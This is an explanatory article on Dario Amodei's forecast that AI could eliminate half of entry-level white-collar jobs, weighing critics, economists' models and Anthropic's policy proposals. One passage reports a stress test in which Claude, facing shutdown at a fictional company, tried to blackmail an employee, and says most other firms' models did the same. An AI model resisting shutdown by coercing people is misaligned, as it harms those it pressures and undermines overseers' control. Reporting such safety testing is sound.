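# Dario Amodei's 60 Minutes warning on entry-level jobs, and the dispute over it

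## What Amodei said on 60 Minutes

On 16 November 2025, the CBS news program 60 Minutes broadcast Anderson Cooper's interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Amodei stood by his forecast from that May that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and sharply raise unemployment within five years.

The warning drew attention partly because Anthropic sells AI to employers. About 80% of the company's revenue came from businesses, and about 300,000 businesses used Claude, according to CBS News' article on the broadcast, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

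Amodei's own words on air were milder than the forecast. In the CBS News article the "half" and the "five years" stand in the reporters' paraphrase, with no figure for unemployment. What the article gives in quotation marks is that he could hardly picture AI failing to have "some significant job impact" if nobody intervened, and that he worried the impact would be broad and "faster than what we've seen with previous technology." A fuller version, with unemployment at 10 to 20% in one to five years, appears in Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation*, a hostile piece that the libertarian magazine ran after the broadcast. Reason presented it as a prediction Amodei "stood by", in wording almost identical to that of the May interview. Most likely, then, Cooper put the old forecast to him and he accepted it. (A machine-made summary of the video on Video Highlight attributes the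 figures to Amodei directly, but it also spells his name "Amade".)

### The interviews of May 2025

The forecast comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column of 28 May 2025 based on an interview in Amodei's office. The famous sentence in that column is the reporters' summary of what he told them. The only unemployment figure in his quoted words is part of a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year, the budget balances, and "20% of people don't have jobs." He accused AI companies and government of "sugar-coating" a possible mass loss of jobs in technology, finance, law and consulting.

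Cooper, who also worked for CNN, interviewed Amodei there the next day. Amodei said "we do need to raise the alarm". CNN's page for the clip, *AI entrepreneur warns of potential future job losses*, quotes that line, but its caption refers to all entry-level jobs, where Amodei had said half. Maruf reported in *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview* that Amodei also told Cooper he had no exact timeline.

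His argument starts from tasks, the types of work that make up a job. On CNN he listed tasks that fill a junior office worker's week (summarizing a document, turning a pile of sources into a report, writing code) and called AI "as good as a smart college student" at them. On 60 Minutes he applied the same reasoning to particular professions, which Fortune (2026) later listed as entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts. He said AI models could already do much of their work.

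Economists call it augmentation when a person uses AI to help with a task, and automation when AI does the task in the person's place. Amodei put the split among Anthropic's users at about 60% augmentation and 40% automation, with automation growing, according to Clare Duffy's CNN article *Why this leading AI CEO is warning the tech could cause mass unemployment*. By November, CBS News reported, Anthropic's researchers were finding that Claude increasingly completed tasks outright. But a consultant who hands a whole report to Claude may still have a full week of other work. Displacement, in which workers lose their jobs because a machine does the work, follows only if the employer decides that the remaining work does not justify the position. Economists also rate occupations by AI exposure, meaning how far AI can do, or is doing, their tasks, but workers in a highly exposed occupation may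 still keep their jobs. Some of the researchers Duffy consulted expected AI to take over certain tasks and leave people more time for harder ones.

Amodei's argument also rests on speed. He told Cooper in May that people adapted to earlier technologies, but that this one looks faster, broader and "harder to adapt to". Reason replied in November that such fears rest on the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. That is a good answer to the claim that lost jobs are never replaced, but a weaker one to Amodei, who worries that five years may be too short for new industries to absorb the people AI displaces. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, went further in an email to Duffy, saying that intelligent machines could also do the new jobs and would probably learn them faster than people.

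### What would count as the forecast coming true

The forecast bundles several claims that can succeed or fail separately.

| Part | Amodei's version | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs | Entry-level white-collar jobs, with technology, finance, law and consulting as the main examples | No official statistic counts them; researchers use stand-ins, such as workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations |
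| What share | Half | The fall in the number of such jobs from its 2025 level |
| By when | One to five years | May 2026 to May 2030 for the Axios version; November 2030 for the broadcast |
| Unemployment | 10 to 20% | The official US rate, which was a little over 4% in 2025 |
| Condition | "Without intervention" | Whether governments act on a scale that could plausibly change the result |

Nothing that happens by 2030 could strictly refute Amodei's forecast, because he said "could" and gave no probability. The forecast was also conditional on a lack of intervention, so anyone can credit a good outcome to whatever governments did in the meantime. Amodei gave some idea of what he meant by intervention when he told Axios that AI companies might pay a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, for the government to redistribute. The ideas that came out of Axios' conversations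 with Anthropic and others also included retraining programs and briefings for Congress. If none of that happens and junior employment in 2030 is close to its 2025 level, it would be fair to call the forecast wrong. The sentence CBS quoted is much safer, because a decline far smaller than half would still count as "some significant job impact."

The source of Amodei's figure of half is unclear. CNN (2025), in its Nightcap newsletter of 30 May, said he had cited no research for it. The newsletter also put his scenario of fast growth and mass joblessness to the labor economist Aaron Sojourner, who said it implied a 30% jump in labor productivity, the output from each hour of work. This is roughly the increase needed if, in one year, output rises by 10% while the number of people in work falls from 96 to 80 of every 100 in the labor force, since each remaining worker must then produce about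 32% more. If the job losses are spread over five years of 10% growth, the increase needed is about 14% a year, still far above the 2 to 3% that Sojourner gave for the arrival of computers in the 1980s and 1990s. His objection applies to the scenario rather than to the forecast about entry-level jobs, which includes no growth rate.

Amodei's unemployment range runs from 10% to 20%, and the two ends would be very different events. The US rate reached 10% in 2009, after the financial crisis, and nearly 15% for a month in the spring of 2020. It has not reached 20% since the 1930s. Duffy noted that a 20% rate would be a fivefold increase.

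The 10% to 20% unemployment range also does not follow from the loss of half the entry-level white-collar jobs alone. The US labor force is roughly 170 million people, so an increase in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work, and an increase to 20% would put about 27 million more out of work. For the entry-level losses alone to account for this, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs in the first case and 54 million in the second, and everyone affected would have to stay unemployed. The upper end, at least, seems to require AI to displace many experienced workers too, or a slump that spreads well beyond offices.

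Entry-level jobs can also disappear while the unemployment rate barely moves. Axios described a sequence in which firms first stop opening new posts, then stop refilling the ones people leave, and only then replace the staff they have. The first two steps involve no layoffs. For example, a consultancy might have 30 junior analysts on a three-year track, with ten moving up or out each year and ten graduates taking their places. If the firm cuts its intake to five, it will have 15 juniors after three years without having dismissed anyone.

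The effect on unemployment depends on what the graduates who were not hired do next. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. A graduate who has no job and keeps applying raises it. One who waits tables counts as employed, and one who goes back to university or stops looking is not counted. Figures by occupation are even less likely to show the change, because US statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, which leaves out anyone who has never had one. In July 2026 Fortune argued that, if firms were replacing junior consultants, lawyers and analysts at the pace Amodei described, unemployment in those occupations should already have diverged from unemployment in other occupations. Anthropic's own economist, Peter McCrory, saw no such divergence. That is decent evidence against mass layoffs, but it does not show whether firms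 are hiring fewer beginners.

After the broadcast, Reason also played down the forecast. It quoted Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who reckoned that losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal "only about six weeks of normal labor-market churn". The comparison is a useful reminder of how many Americans change jobs in an ordinary month. But most churn comes from people leaving jobs that someone else usually fills, while the forecast is about jobs that would disappear.

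### The other dangers he raised

Amodei also discussed risks other than job losses. "We're thinking about the misuse," he said, and about "losing control of the model." According to CBS News, about 60 research teams at Anthropic were working on threats, safeguards and economic effects, and one group tested whether each new Claude could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

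On control, the program showed an extreme stress test in which Claude, facing shutdown at a fictional company, tried to blackmail the employee who could prevent it. Anthropic said that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies did the same, and that Claude no longer did so after the company made changes. On misuse, the program covered a real case. Anthropic had announced the week before that hackers it believed were backed by China had used Claude to spy on companies and foreign governments. Quartz put the number of targets at 30. Amodei said the company had detected the operations and shut them down. He also talked about AI's benefits, especially his hope that it could compress a century of medical progress into five or ten years.

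Amodei also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with decisions about AI "being made by a few companies", including his own. Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei answered. Rogelberg (2026) reported the exchange for Fortune in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. Amodei called for "responsible and thoughtful regulation". At that point, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their models for safety.

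### "Safety theater" and the question of motive

People had questioned Amodei's motives before the broadcast. In May 2025 the futurist Tracey Follows told Duffy that Amodei's message was part truth-telling and part "market positioning", and that it would let Anthropic say later that it had warned people. In Axios, Amodei answered the charge of hype by saying that skeptics should ask themselves "what if they're right?" In October David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused him of "fear-mongering". Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the jobs forecast itself.

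Cooper told Amodei that some people called Anthropic's approach "safety theater", a show of caution that was good for business. Amodei replied that "some of the things just can be verified now", that others would depend on the future, and that "we're calling it as best we can." Reason called this equivocation, but it quoted only the last part of the answer. The first part is a fair defense of the safety work, since outsiders can repeat a blackmail test and the victims of a hack can check their own systems. It does little to defend the jobs forecast, which can't be verified yet.

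Reason mainly objected to regulation, arguing that the cost of complying with AI rules would favor Anthropic and other rich incumbents and shut out newcomers who could not afford it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related charge about the hacking disclosure, saying that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were using dubious studies to frighten legislators into regulating open-source models "out of existence". Reason's piece came out after the program, so Amodei could not answer it there. He had told Axios in May that a token tax was plainly not in his economic interest. That is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, though he risked little by proposing a tax that no legislature was close to passing. Reason's complaint is also stronger against safety-testing rules, which would burden start-ups most, than against a tax that rises with revenue. Amodei's forecast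 could still be correct even if it serves his interests.

Amodei has since shifted his emphasis. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 he was citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that making something cheaper to produce can raise demand so much that more of the input is used.

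## The case made by Jensen Huang and other industry leaders

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, is Amodei's most persistent critic in the industry. Nvidia's chips train and run most AI models. Huang agrees that AI will change every job and eliminate some, but he expects it to create more jobs than it destroys. He made the core of this argument months before the 60 Minutes broadcast and added to it throughout 2026.

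### Running out of ideas

At a press briefing at the VivaTech trade show in Paris on 11 June 2025, two weeks after the Axios column, Huang said he "pretty much" disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) reports his reasons, which were mostly about Amodei's motives. According to Huang, Amodei thinks AI is so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that Amodei had ever claimed this, and pointed to his support for a national transparency standard that would also cover Anthropic. On jobs, Huang argued that "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people."

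The rule is too strong, because plenty of companies have become more productive and cut staff. Huang gave a better version in July. He said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* that Amodei's warning would be "absolutely correct" if people had no new ideas and the world needed only the work it already does. He similarly told CNN that productivity gains lead to job losses only if "the world runs out of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*). He doubts that it will, because productivity and employment have grown together for 300 years.

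Huang accepts Amodei's reasoning for a world with a fixed amount of work, but disagrees with him about how fast the amount of work can grow. One of Huang's examples was farming, where machines did not leave everybody without work. That is true of the economy as a whole, but people eat only a little more when food gets cheaper, and American farms went from employing about four in ten workers in 1900 to fewer than two in a hundred today. The new jobs were elsewhere, and they often went to farmers' children rather than the farmers themselves. If junior office work follows the same course as farm work, Amodei will be right about entry-level white-collar jobs even though Huang is right about total employment.

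Huang's appeal to history also does not address Amodei's worry about speed. Huang described to Axios a worker who has given up all their old tasks and has a better job, but he placed that worker ten years in the future. Axios also noted that both men expect AI to be smarter than humans soon. If that happens, Korinek's objection that machines could take the new jobs too applies.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded to Huang in the same Axios piece only by defending the decision to raise the subject, which he called "a matter of pragmatism".

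### A job's purpose and its tasks

After the broadcast, Huang relied less on history and more on an argument about what a job is. The show notes for his January 2026 appearance on No Priors, a technology podcast, list a "task vs. purpose framework" among the topics. That spring he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the purpose of a job and the tasks and tools used to do it "are related, not the same" (Fortune, 2026). *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a fuller version he gave in July at an event for start-up founders. He argued that a job's purpose involves many tasks, and that AI can take over some of them while the purpose remains. For example, a software engineer's task is coding, but the purpose is to solve problems and spot new needs.

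Whether the job survives then depends on how much work remains. Suppose a small law firm reviews 100 company sales a year. For each sale, junior lawyers spend 60 hours reading documents, and senior lawyers spend 40 hours advising and negotiating. If each lawyer works 2,000 hours a year, the firm needs three juniors and two seniors. If AI cuts the reading to six hours per sale, the firm's purpose is the same, but 100 sales need only 2.3 lawyers instead of five.

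To keep all five busy, the firm has to find about 217 sales a year. If it passes the savings on, each review costs clients a little under half of what it did, so clients must buy more than twice as many and spend at least as much in total as before. Demand grows that much for some services but not for others. Lower legal fees will not make companies sell themselves more often, though small businesses that used to skip the review might start paying for one.

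Even if the extra clients come, the juniors' jobs may not be safe. At 217 sales, reading fills about two-thirds of one job, while advising and negotiating fill more than four. The firm has as many lawyers as before, but nearly all the remaining work is the kind it used to give to seniors. It would need 1,000 sales to keep three juniors busy with reading alone.

Huang's argument therefore also depends on employers letting beginners do harder work earlier, with AI's help. This could well happen. He told CNN that AI helps people who know less to catch up, and a profession that trains no juniors eventually has no seniors. But a firm can avoid the cost of training by hiring people trained elsewhere, and if enough firms do this, the shortage of senior workers appears only years later.

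Huang relies on the growth in demand described by the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, likewise expects law, accounting and consulting to employ more people because their markets will grow so much as services get cheaper. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, presents Slok's argument alongside Huang's claim that the world needs a trillion lines of code a day rather than a billion.

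One weakness of the comparison is that an efficient steam engine still needed coal, whereas a task that AI does from start to finish may need no lawyer or programmer. More demand for that task then means more use of AI, and people gain work only from the tasks AI doesn't do. Huang himself said that people no longer have to type the code, so a thousandfold increase in code would be weak evidence about the number of engineers.

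### The evidence Huang cites

Huang's best evidence is about software. In May 2026 he illustrated the difference between a job's tasks and its purpose with data from the job site Indeed that showed rising demand for software engineers. In June he told Bloomberg that the number of software engineers was climbing and that talk of AI reducing jobs was "complete nonsense" (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Job Losses Are Complete Nonsense*).

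The evidence supports the claim about demand. Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory found that job postings for software engineers had rebounded since May 2025 by more than the average for other jobs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese report on his work. This is awkward for Amodei, who put technology first among the threatened fields. However, a posting doesn't always lead to a hire, and the rebound followed a steep fall after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. Demand for experienced engineers alone could also raise the total. McCrory conceded that young people were finding it harder to get jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI.

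Huang also often cites radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study that found about 12% more practicing radiologists in 2022 than in 2010. Huang attributes the growth to faster scan reading, which lets hospitals work through a backlog of patients.

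The example shows that a confident prediction from an AI expert can fail badly, but it is weaker evidence that AI created the extra jobs. The period began before Hinton's prediction and ended before the current generation of AI models arrived, and the US population grew by about 8% during it. The number of radiologists also depends on how many training places hospitals offer. Law firms and banks have no comparable system of training places, so they can hire fewer beginners.

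Huang also estimated in May that AI had created more than half a million jobs in the last few years. Ma reports no method behind the figure. Goldman Sachs, in a tracker that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, estimated that AI was causing a net loss of 11,000 jobs a month in the most affected industries, or about 130,000 a year. Both numbers could be correct, since Huang counted jobs created anywhere and Goldman counted net losses in particular industries.

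By September Huang was predicting "hundreds of thousands" of new jobs, many in skilled trades (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*). Those jobs would be welcome, but openings for electricians at a data center would do little for a graduate who trained as a financial analyst. The number is also small next to the roughly 10 million extra unemployed people that even the low end of Amodei's range implies.

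Huang's second complaint is that the warnings do harm. In the May interview he called the idea of AI eliminating half of entry-level jobs "ridiculous" and said that some chief executives develop a "God complex" and think they know everything. He worried that the warnings would put students off software engineering just when the country needed more engineers.

Huang returned to this in September on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast, in an interview that Scribner (2026) reported for Axios in *Enough predictions*. Huang used the title phrase in response to Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, not in response to the jobs forecast. But he added that alarm could scare young people away from college, and he called the alarmists' record "horrible". He has a point that false alarms can do harm, but false reassurance could also mislead students, and Huang asked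 for evidence-based claims while making some large predictions of his own. His phrase "complete nonsense" also doesn't fit his own view, since he had admitted in January that some jobs would disappear altogether.

### Other leaders, and who profits

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has moved toward Huang's side. He once said that even a chief executive's job was not immune to AI, but in May 2026 he said AI would not lead to a "jobs apocalypse". Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, is closer to Amodei. He warned in 2025 that AI would reduce Amazon's corporate workforce, which is a much narrower claim than Amodei's and one whose outcome he can strongly influence. Bill Gates is also gloomier than Huang, who publicly disputed Gates's views on job losses in August 2026, according to webindia123's *AI job disruption inevitable, but tech will be net job creator* (2026).

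Each side's position suits its business. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI, and in July 2025 it became the most valuable company in history, at $4 trillion. It gains when many buyers adopt AI quickly, and fear of unemployment could slow that adoption. Anthropic's customers are mostly employers, so Amodei's forecast is also a strong claim about its product. When he published a long essay on AI's risks in January 2026, Quartz wrote that he was speaking "from a podium built out of venture capital".

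In June 2026 Business Insider linked a softer tone on jobs from Amodei, Altman and others to their companies' planned stock market listings, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). Commercial motives could explain both the earlier warnings and the later reassurance, so they are a poor guide to which is correct. Yann LeCun advised listening to economists on this subject instead of Amodei. That is sensible because building AI doesn't teach anyone how labor markets adjust, though economists also disagree widely.

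### How Amodei's position changed in 2026

Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is his gloomiest about work and contains his best answer to Huang. Earlier machines replaced particular kinds of labor, so people could move to other kinds. Amodei argued that AI is a general substitute for human labor, which is why he shares Korinek's doubt about the new jobs. Ojha also notes in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* that AI models have gone from mediocre to very strong at coding. If they improve in the same way elsewhere, they may displace people by level of ability rather than by profession, and retraining would help much less. In the law firm, AI would take over the reading first and then the advising.

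Amodei's argument depends on AI continuing to improve. He wrote that if it does, it will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years, though Axios quoted him conceding that this is "not certain". The argument is good if he is right about the technology, but much less persuasive if AI remains unable to do some part of most jobs, such as dealing with people face to face.

On 5 May 2026, on stage with JPMorgan Chase head Jamie Dimon, Amodei sounded much more like Huang. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he cited both the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that the slowest part of a system limits its overall speed. If people are the slowest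 part, the work only they can do becomes the bottleneck. But at ten times the productivity, everyone can keep their job only if customers want ten times the output.

Amodei repeated his old caveat about speed, though, and said the strain could cause a "big disruption". He added that companies could choose to do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people. Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei's tone had changed either because he had learned something or because gloom had become politically damaging while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon.

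About a month later, Amodei was less optimistic. On 10 June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted governments and companies to have time to respond. His proposals included better statistics, incentives for firms to keep their staff, and, if demand for labor fell permanently, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

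Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework alongside the essay, with measures that depend on the unemployment rate:

| US unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for the public, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy workers |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people whose benefits have run out and to newcomers who cannot find work, rules or incentives to slow displacement |
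| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; basic income, public AI wealth funds and taxes on AI use as options to study |

Much of the first row would do little for the people in Amodei's forecast. Wage insurance temporarily tops up the pay of workers who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Anthropic cites US evidence that it increases employment enough to cover its cost, and less encouraging studies from Canada and Germany. It cannot help a graduate who has never had a job. The payments for newcomers begin when unemployment reaches around 10%, and the loss of entry-level jobs alone might never push it that high. Training grants and the investment accounts, which Anthropic wants to extend to young adults entering work, are more relevant, but the company concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to cushion near-term job losses.

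The framework is also more cautious than some news coverage suggested. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) opened by reporting that Amodei had called on governments to tax AI companies to pay for a basic income. He had suggested this only if demand for labor fell permanently, and Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. The tax on AI use that Amodei had floated in May 2025 now appears in the framework only among the options for the worst case.

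Amodei answered the accusation of "doom marketing" in a Bloomberg interview the same month. He said that he always discusses remedies but short social media clips leave them out, and that his concern was "of the same order" as before. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) also describes an ABC News interview in which he repeated the forecast, including its unemployment range. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in July that Amodei had "walked this prediction back", which fairly describes his tone in May but not what he said in June. Amodei shifted his emphasis, first toward new kinds of work and then toward policy, but did not withdraw the forecast.

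Headlines from late 2026 can suggest that Amodei issued a new warning. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026), published on 3 November, gives the figures from May 2025. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026), published on 25 November, refers only to "some" entry-level jobs in its summary. Both probably repeat the earlier warning. A reader who took it as new would put the deadline in late 2031 instead of May 2030.

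Amodei said that risks to employment could affect how fast companies deploy AI in the United States, but he opposed a pause by the US industry alone, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), published on 7 December. This matches Anthropic's June framework, which supported rules to slow job displacement at around 10% unemployment only if they applied to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

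## What economic models say about the forecast

Like Amodei, economists start by looking at tasks, but most have reached milder conclusions, partly because few jobs consist of a single task. In April 2026, Casselman's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reported a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI would reshape more than half of US jobs within two to three years but replace far fewer.

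In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), MIT labor economist David Autor and his coauthor Thompson argue that AI will change the value of expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs. They found in earlier work that automating the simpler parts of an occupation makes the remaining job more skilled and better paid, while automating the expert parts does the opposite. An accountant who no longer types in receipts, for example, spends more time on the judgments clients pay most for. Automating the simpler parts is good for people who already have the expertise, but less clearly good for beginners, who have usually gained expertise by doing that simpler work.

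Other economists doubt that firms will adopt AI quickly. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale, told Casselman that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitized them, and that it took a pandemic to make companies use videoconferencing. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate* that factories took more than forty years to get the most out of electricity because they had to redesign their floors. If AI spreads that slowly, older workers can retire and younger ones can train for something else, which would address Amodei's worry about speed. But AI may well spread faster. By April nearly one in five US companies reported using it in the previous two weeks, and a new firm built around AI has no old routines to redesign. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, doesn't think the productivity gains will take decades "this time".

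Economists also expect displaced workers to find other work. Autor thinks demand for health care, education and computer code is close to limitless. About 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to Tawil. That change took place over 78 years, however, and Tawil also cites the hand-weavers of the early 19th century, whose wages and employment fell sharply after the mechanized loom spread.

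Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, has made one of the smallest estimates of AI's effect on output. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) place it slightly below their mildest scenario, in which AI makes US output 1.6% higher by 2030 than it would otherwise be. That gain is small because it is a product of several fractions. AI can help with 20% of the economy's tasks, and people use it 20% of the times they do those tasks, so it affects only 4% of work. It raises productivity there by about 35%. Because labor receives 60% of national income, the economy's overall efficiency rises by about 0.7%. Additional investment accounts for the rest of the 1.6%.

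Automation could still eliminate many jobs even if it adds little to output. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it replaces workers but saves little money. A supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant may be an example. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore better evidence against Amodei's scenario of 10% annual growth than against his forecast of job losses.

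### Economists who have changed their minds

By April 2026 most economists still saw little sign that AI was disrupting the job market, but Casselman found them taking the possibility more seriously. Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago, was skeptical when ChatGPT came out but changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through a problem step by step. Others changed theirs in early 2026, after seeing AI agents such as Claude Code, which writes software on request. Daniel Rock, of the University of Pennsylvania, said AI had not hit the labor market yet, "but I think it's coming."

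In a survey of economists published around the same time, most respondents expected somewhat faster growth, within historical patterns. They considered very rapid improvement in AI unlikely but plausible, and expected millions of jobs to disappear if it happened. Much of their disagreement with Amodei is therefore about how soon very capable AI will arrive and spread, rather than how it would affect office work.

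In July more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter called "We Must Act Now". Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR organized it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signers wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They listed large-scale job displacement among the risks and called for research and new institutions to steer AI toward complementing people.

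Acemoglu also signed. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption, though he has called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless".

The signers gave no figure for job losses, and their horizon was ten years rather than five, so signing did not amount to endorsing Amodei's forecast. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Half expected no change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). As with Huang's argument, entry-level jobs could still fall even if the total number of jobs did not change.

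### Whether the forecast's two numbers fit together

On the day Axios published the forecast, the writer Robin Sloan objected that the column didn't include the number of entry-level white-collar jobs. In *What do people do all day?*, Sloan (2025) saw this omission as part of a general vagueness about what Americans do for work. The think tank ITIF, whose president had dismissed the forecast as six weeks of normal churn, later published *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), which puts these jobs at less than 15% of the labor force.

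In October 2026, the US labor force was 170.7 million people, with 7.1 million (4.1%) unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). At that size, ITIF's limit is 25.6 million jobs, and losing half of them, as in the forecast, would mean 12.8 million jobs lost.

Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs could therefore raise unemployment to the low end of Amodei's range, which needs about 10 million more unemployed people, but only if nearly four in five of the people affected were unemployed at the same time. That loss could not produce the high end, which needs about 27 million, because even if all of those jobs disappeared and nobody found other work, the unemployment rate would reach only about 19%.

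Amodei's "one to five years" covers both a severe labor market crisis and something much milder, because the pace of the job losses matters as much as the total. Spread over five years, 12.8 million losses come to about 2.6 million a year, which matches the figure ITIF uses to argue that the damage would be manageable. At that pace, unemployment would reach 10% only if each person who lost a job stayed out of work for almost four years. If all the losses came within one year, it would reach 10% if each person was out of work for just over nine months.

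Anthropic's economists calculated in March 2026 that unemployment would rise from 4% to 13% if employers laid off the tenth of workers most exposed to AI. They were illustrating how large a shock their methods could detect, not predicting such layoffs. The calculation assumes that nobody laid off finds another job. A tenth of US workers is about 16 million people, which is more than half the number of entry-level white-collar jobs by ITIF's estimate. That group would include experienced programmers and customer service representatives.

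Economists also disagree about which workers belong in that tenth. Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist, compared five measures of AI exposure. Some are based on what people use AI for, and others on what AI could do in theory. Lichtenberg reports that the measures differed most for the jobs people usually call at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

### The September 2026 model

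These calculations assume a length of unemployment for displaced workers, which Korinek and colleagues try to work out. The Anthropic Institute published their paper in September 2026, and the authors have close ties to Anthropic. Korinek works there while on leave from the University of Virginia, and Peter McCrory is its head of economics. The other authors are Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher and Tess Cotter. Acemoglu and Autor were among the outside economists who commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

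The model divides occupations into two groups, and AI directly affects only the first. This cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, which together employ 62% of workers. The second group covers all other jobs, including construction, transport and food service. The split is coarse. For instance, it puts registered nurses in the cognitive group, although Anthropic's public summary names nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into.

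In the paper's model, AI first takes over some cognitive work. People do a task such as reviewing a contract many times, and AI use spreads from one review to the next. The paper estimates that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it about a tenth of the times they did those tasks, or for 1.4% of all work. Each time, AI either does the work alone or helps a person do it. Automation can also create new tasks for people.

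Demand for cognitive labor then falls, because machines take over automated work and people need fewer hours for work they do with AI's help. Lower costs bring in more orders, but in the model these restore only half the hours saved. This assumption largely rules out the Jevons paradox, on which Huang relies. It corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that a 10% fall in the cost of a task raises demand for it by about 5%. The paper acknowledges that published estimates range from below one to above one. With a value above one, demand for the hours of people working with AI would rise. Choosing 0.5 therefore pushes the model toward job losses, and some reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all.

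If pay for cognitive work fell far enough, employers would have reason to keep everyone. But pay adjusts slowly. Under the model's assumptions, half the remaining gap closes each year. In the meantime, employers want fewer workers at the going wage. They stop replacing people who leave and lay people off only if that isn't enough, much as in the sequence Axios described.

The people who lose out must look for work in other occupations, which are growing because the economy is richer, but switching is hard. In the 2010s, only 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job did so outside the cognitive group, and the share was 10% among managers and professionals. The two larger scenarios make switching even harder. Unemployment rises when cognitive occupations shed workers faster than other occupations hire them.

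The three scenarios differ in how quickly AI advances and how disruptive it is:

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of all work involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
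| **Results** | | | |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
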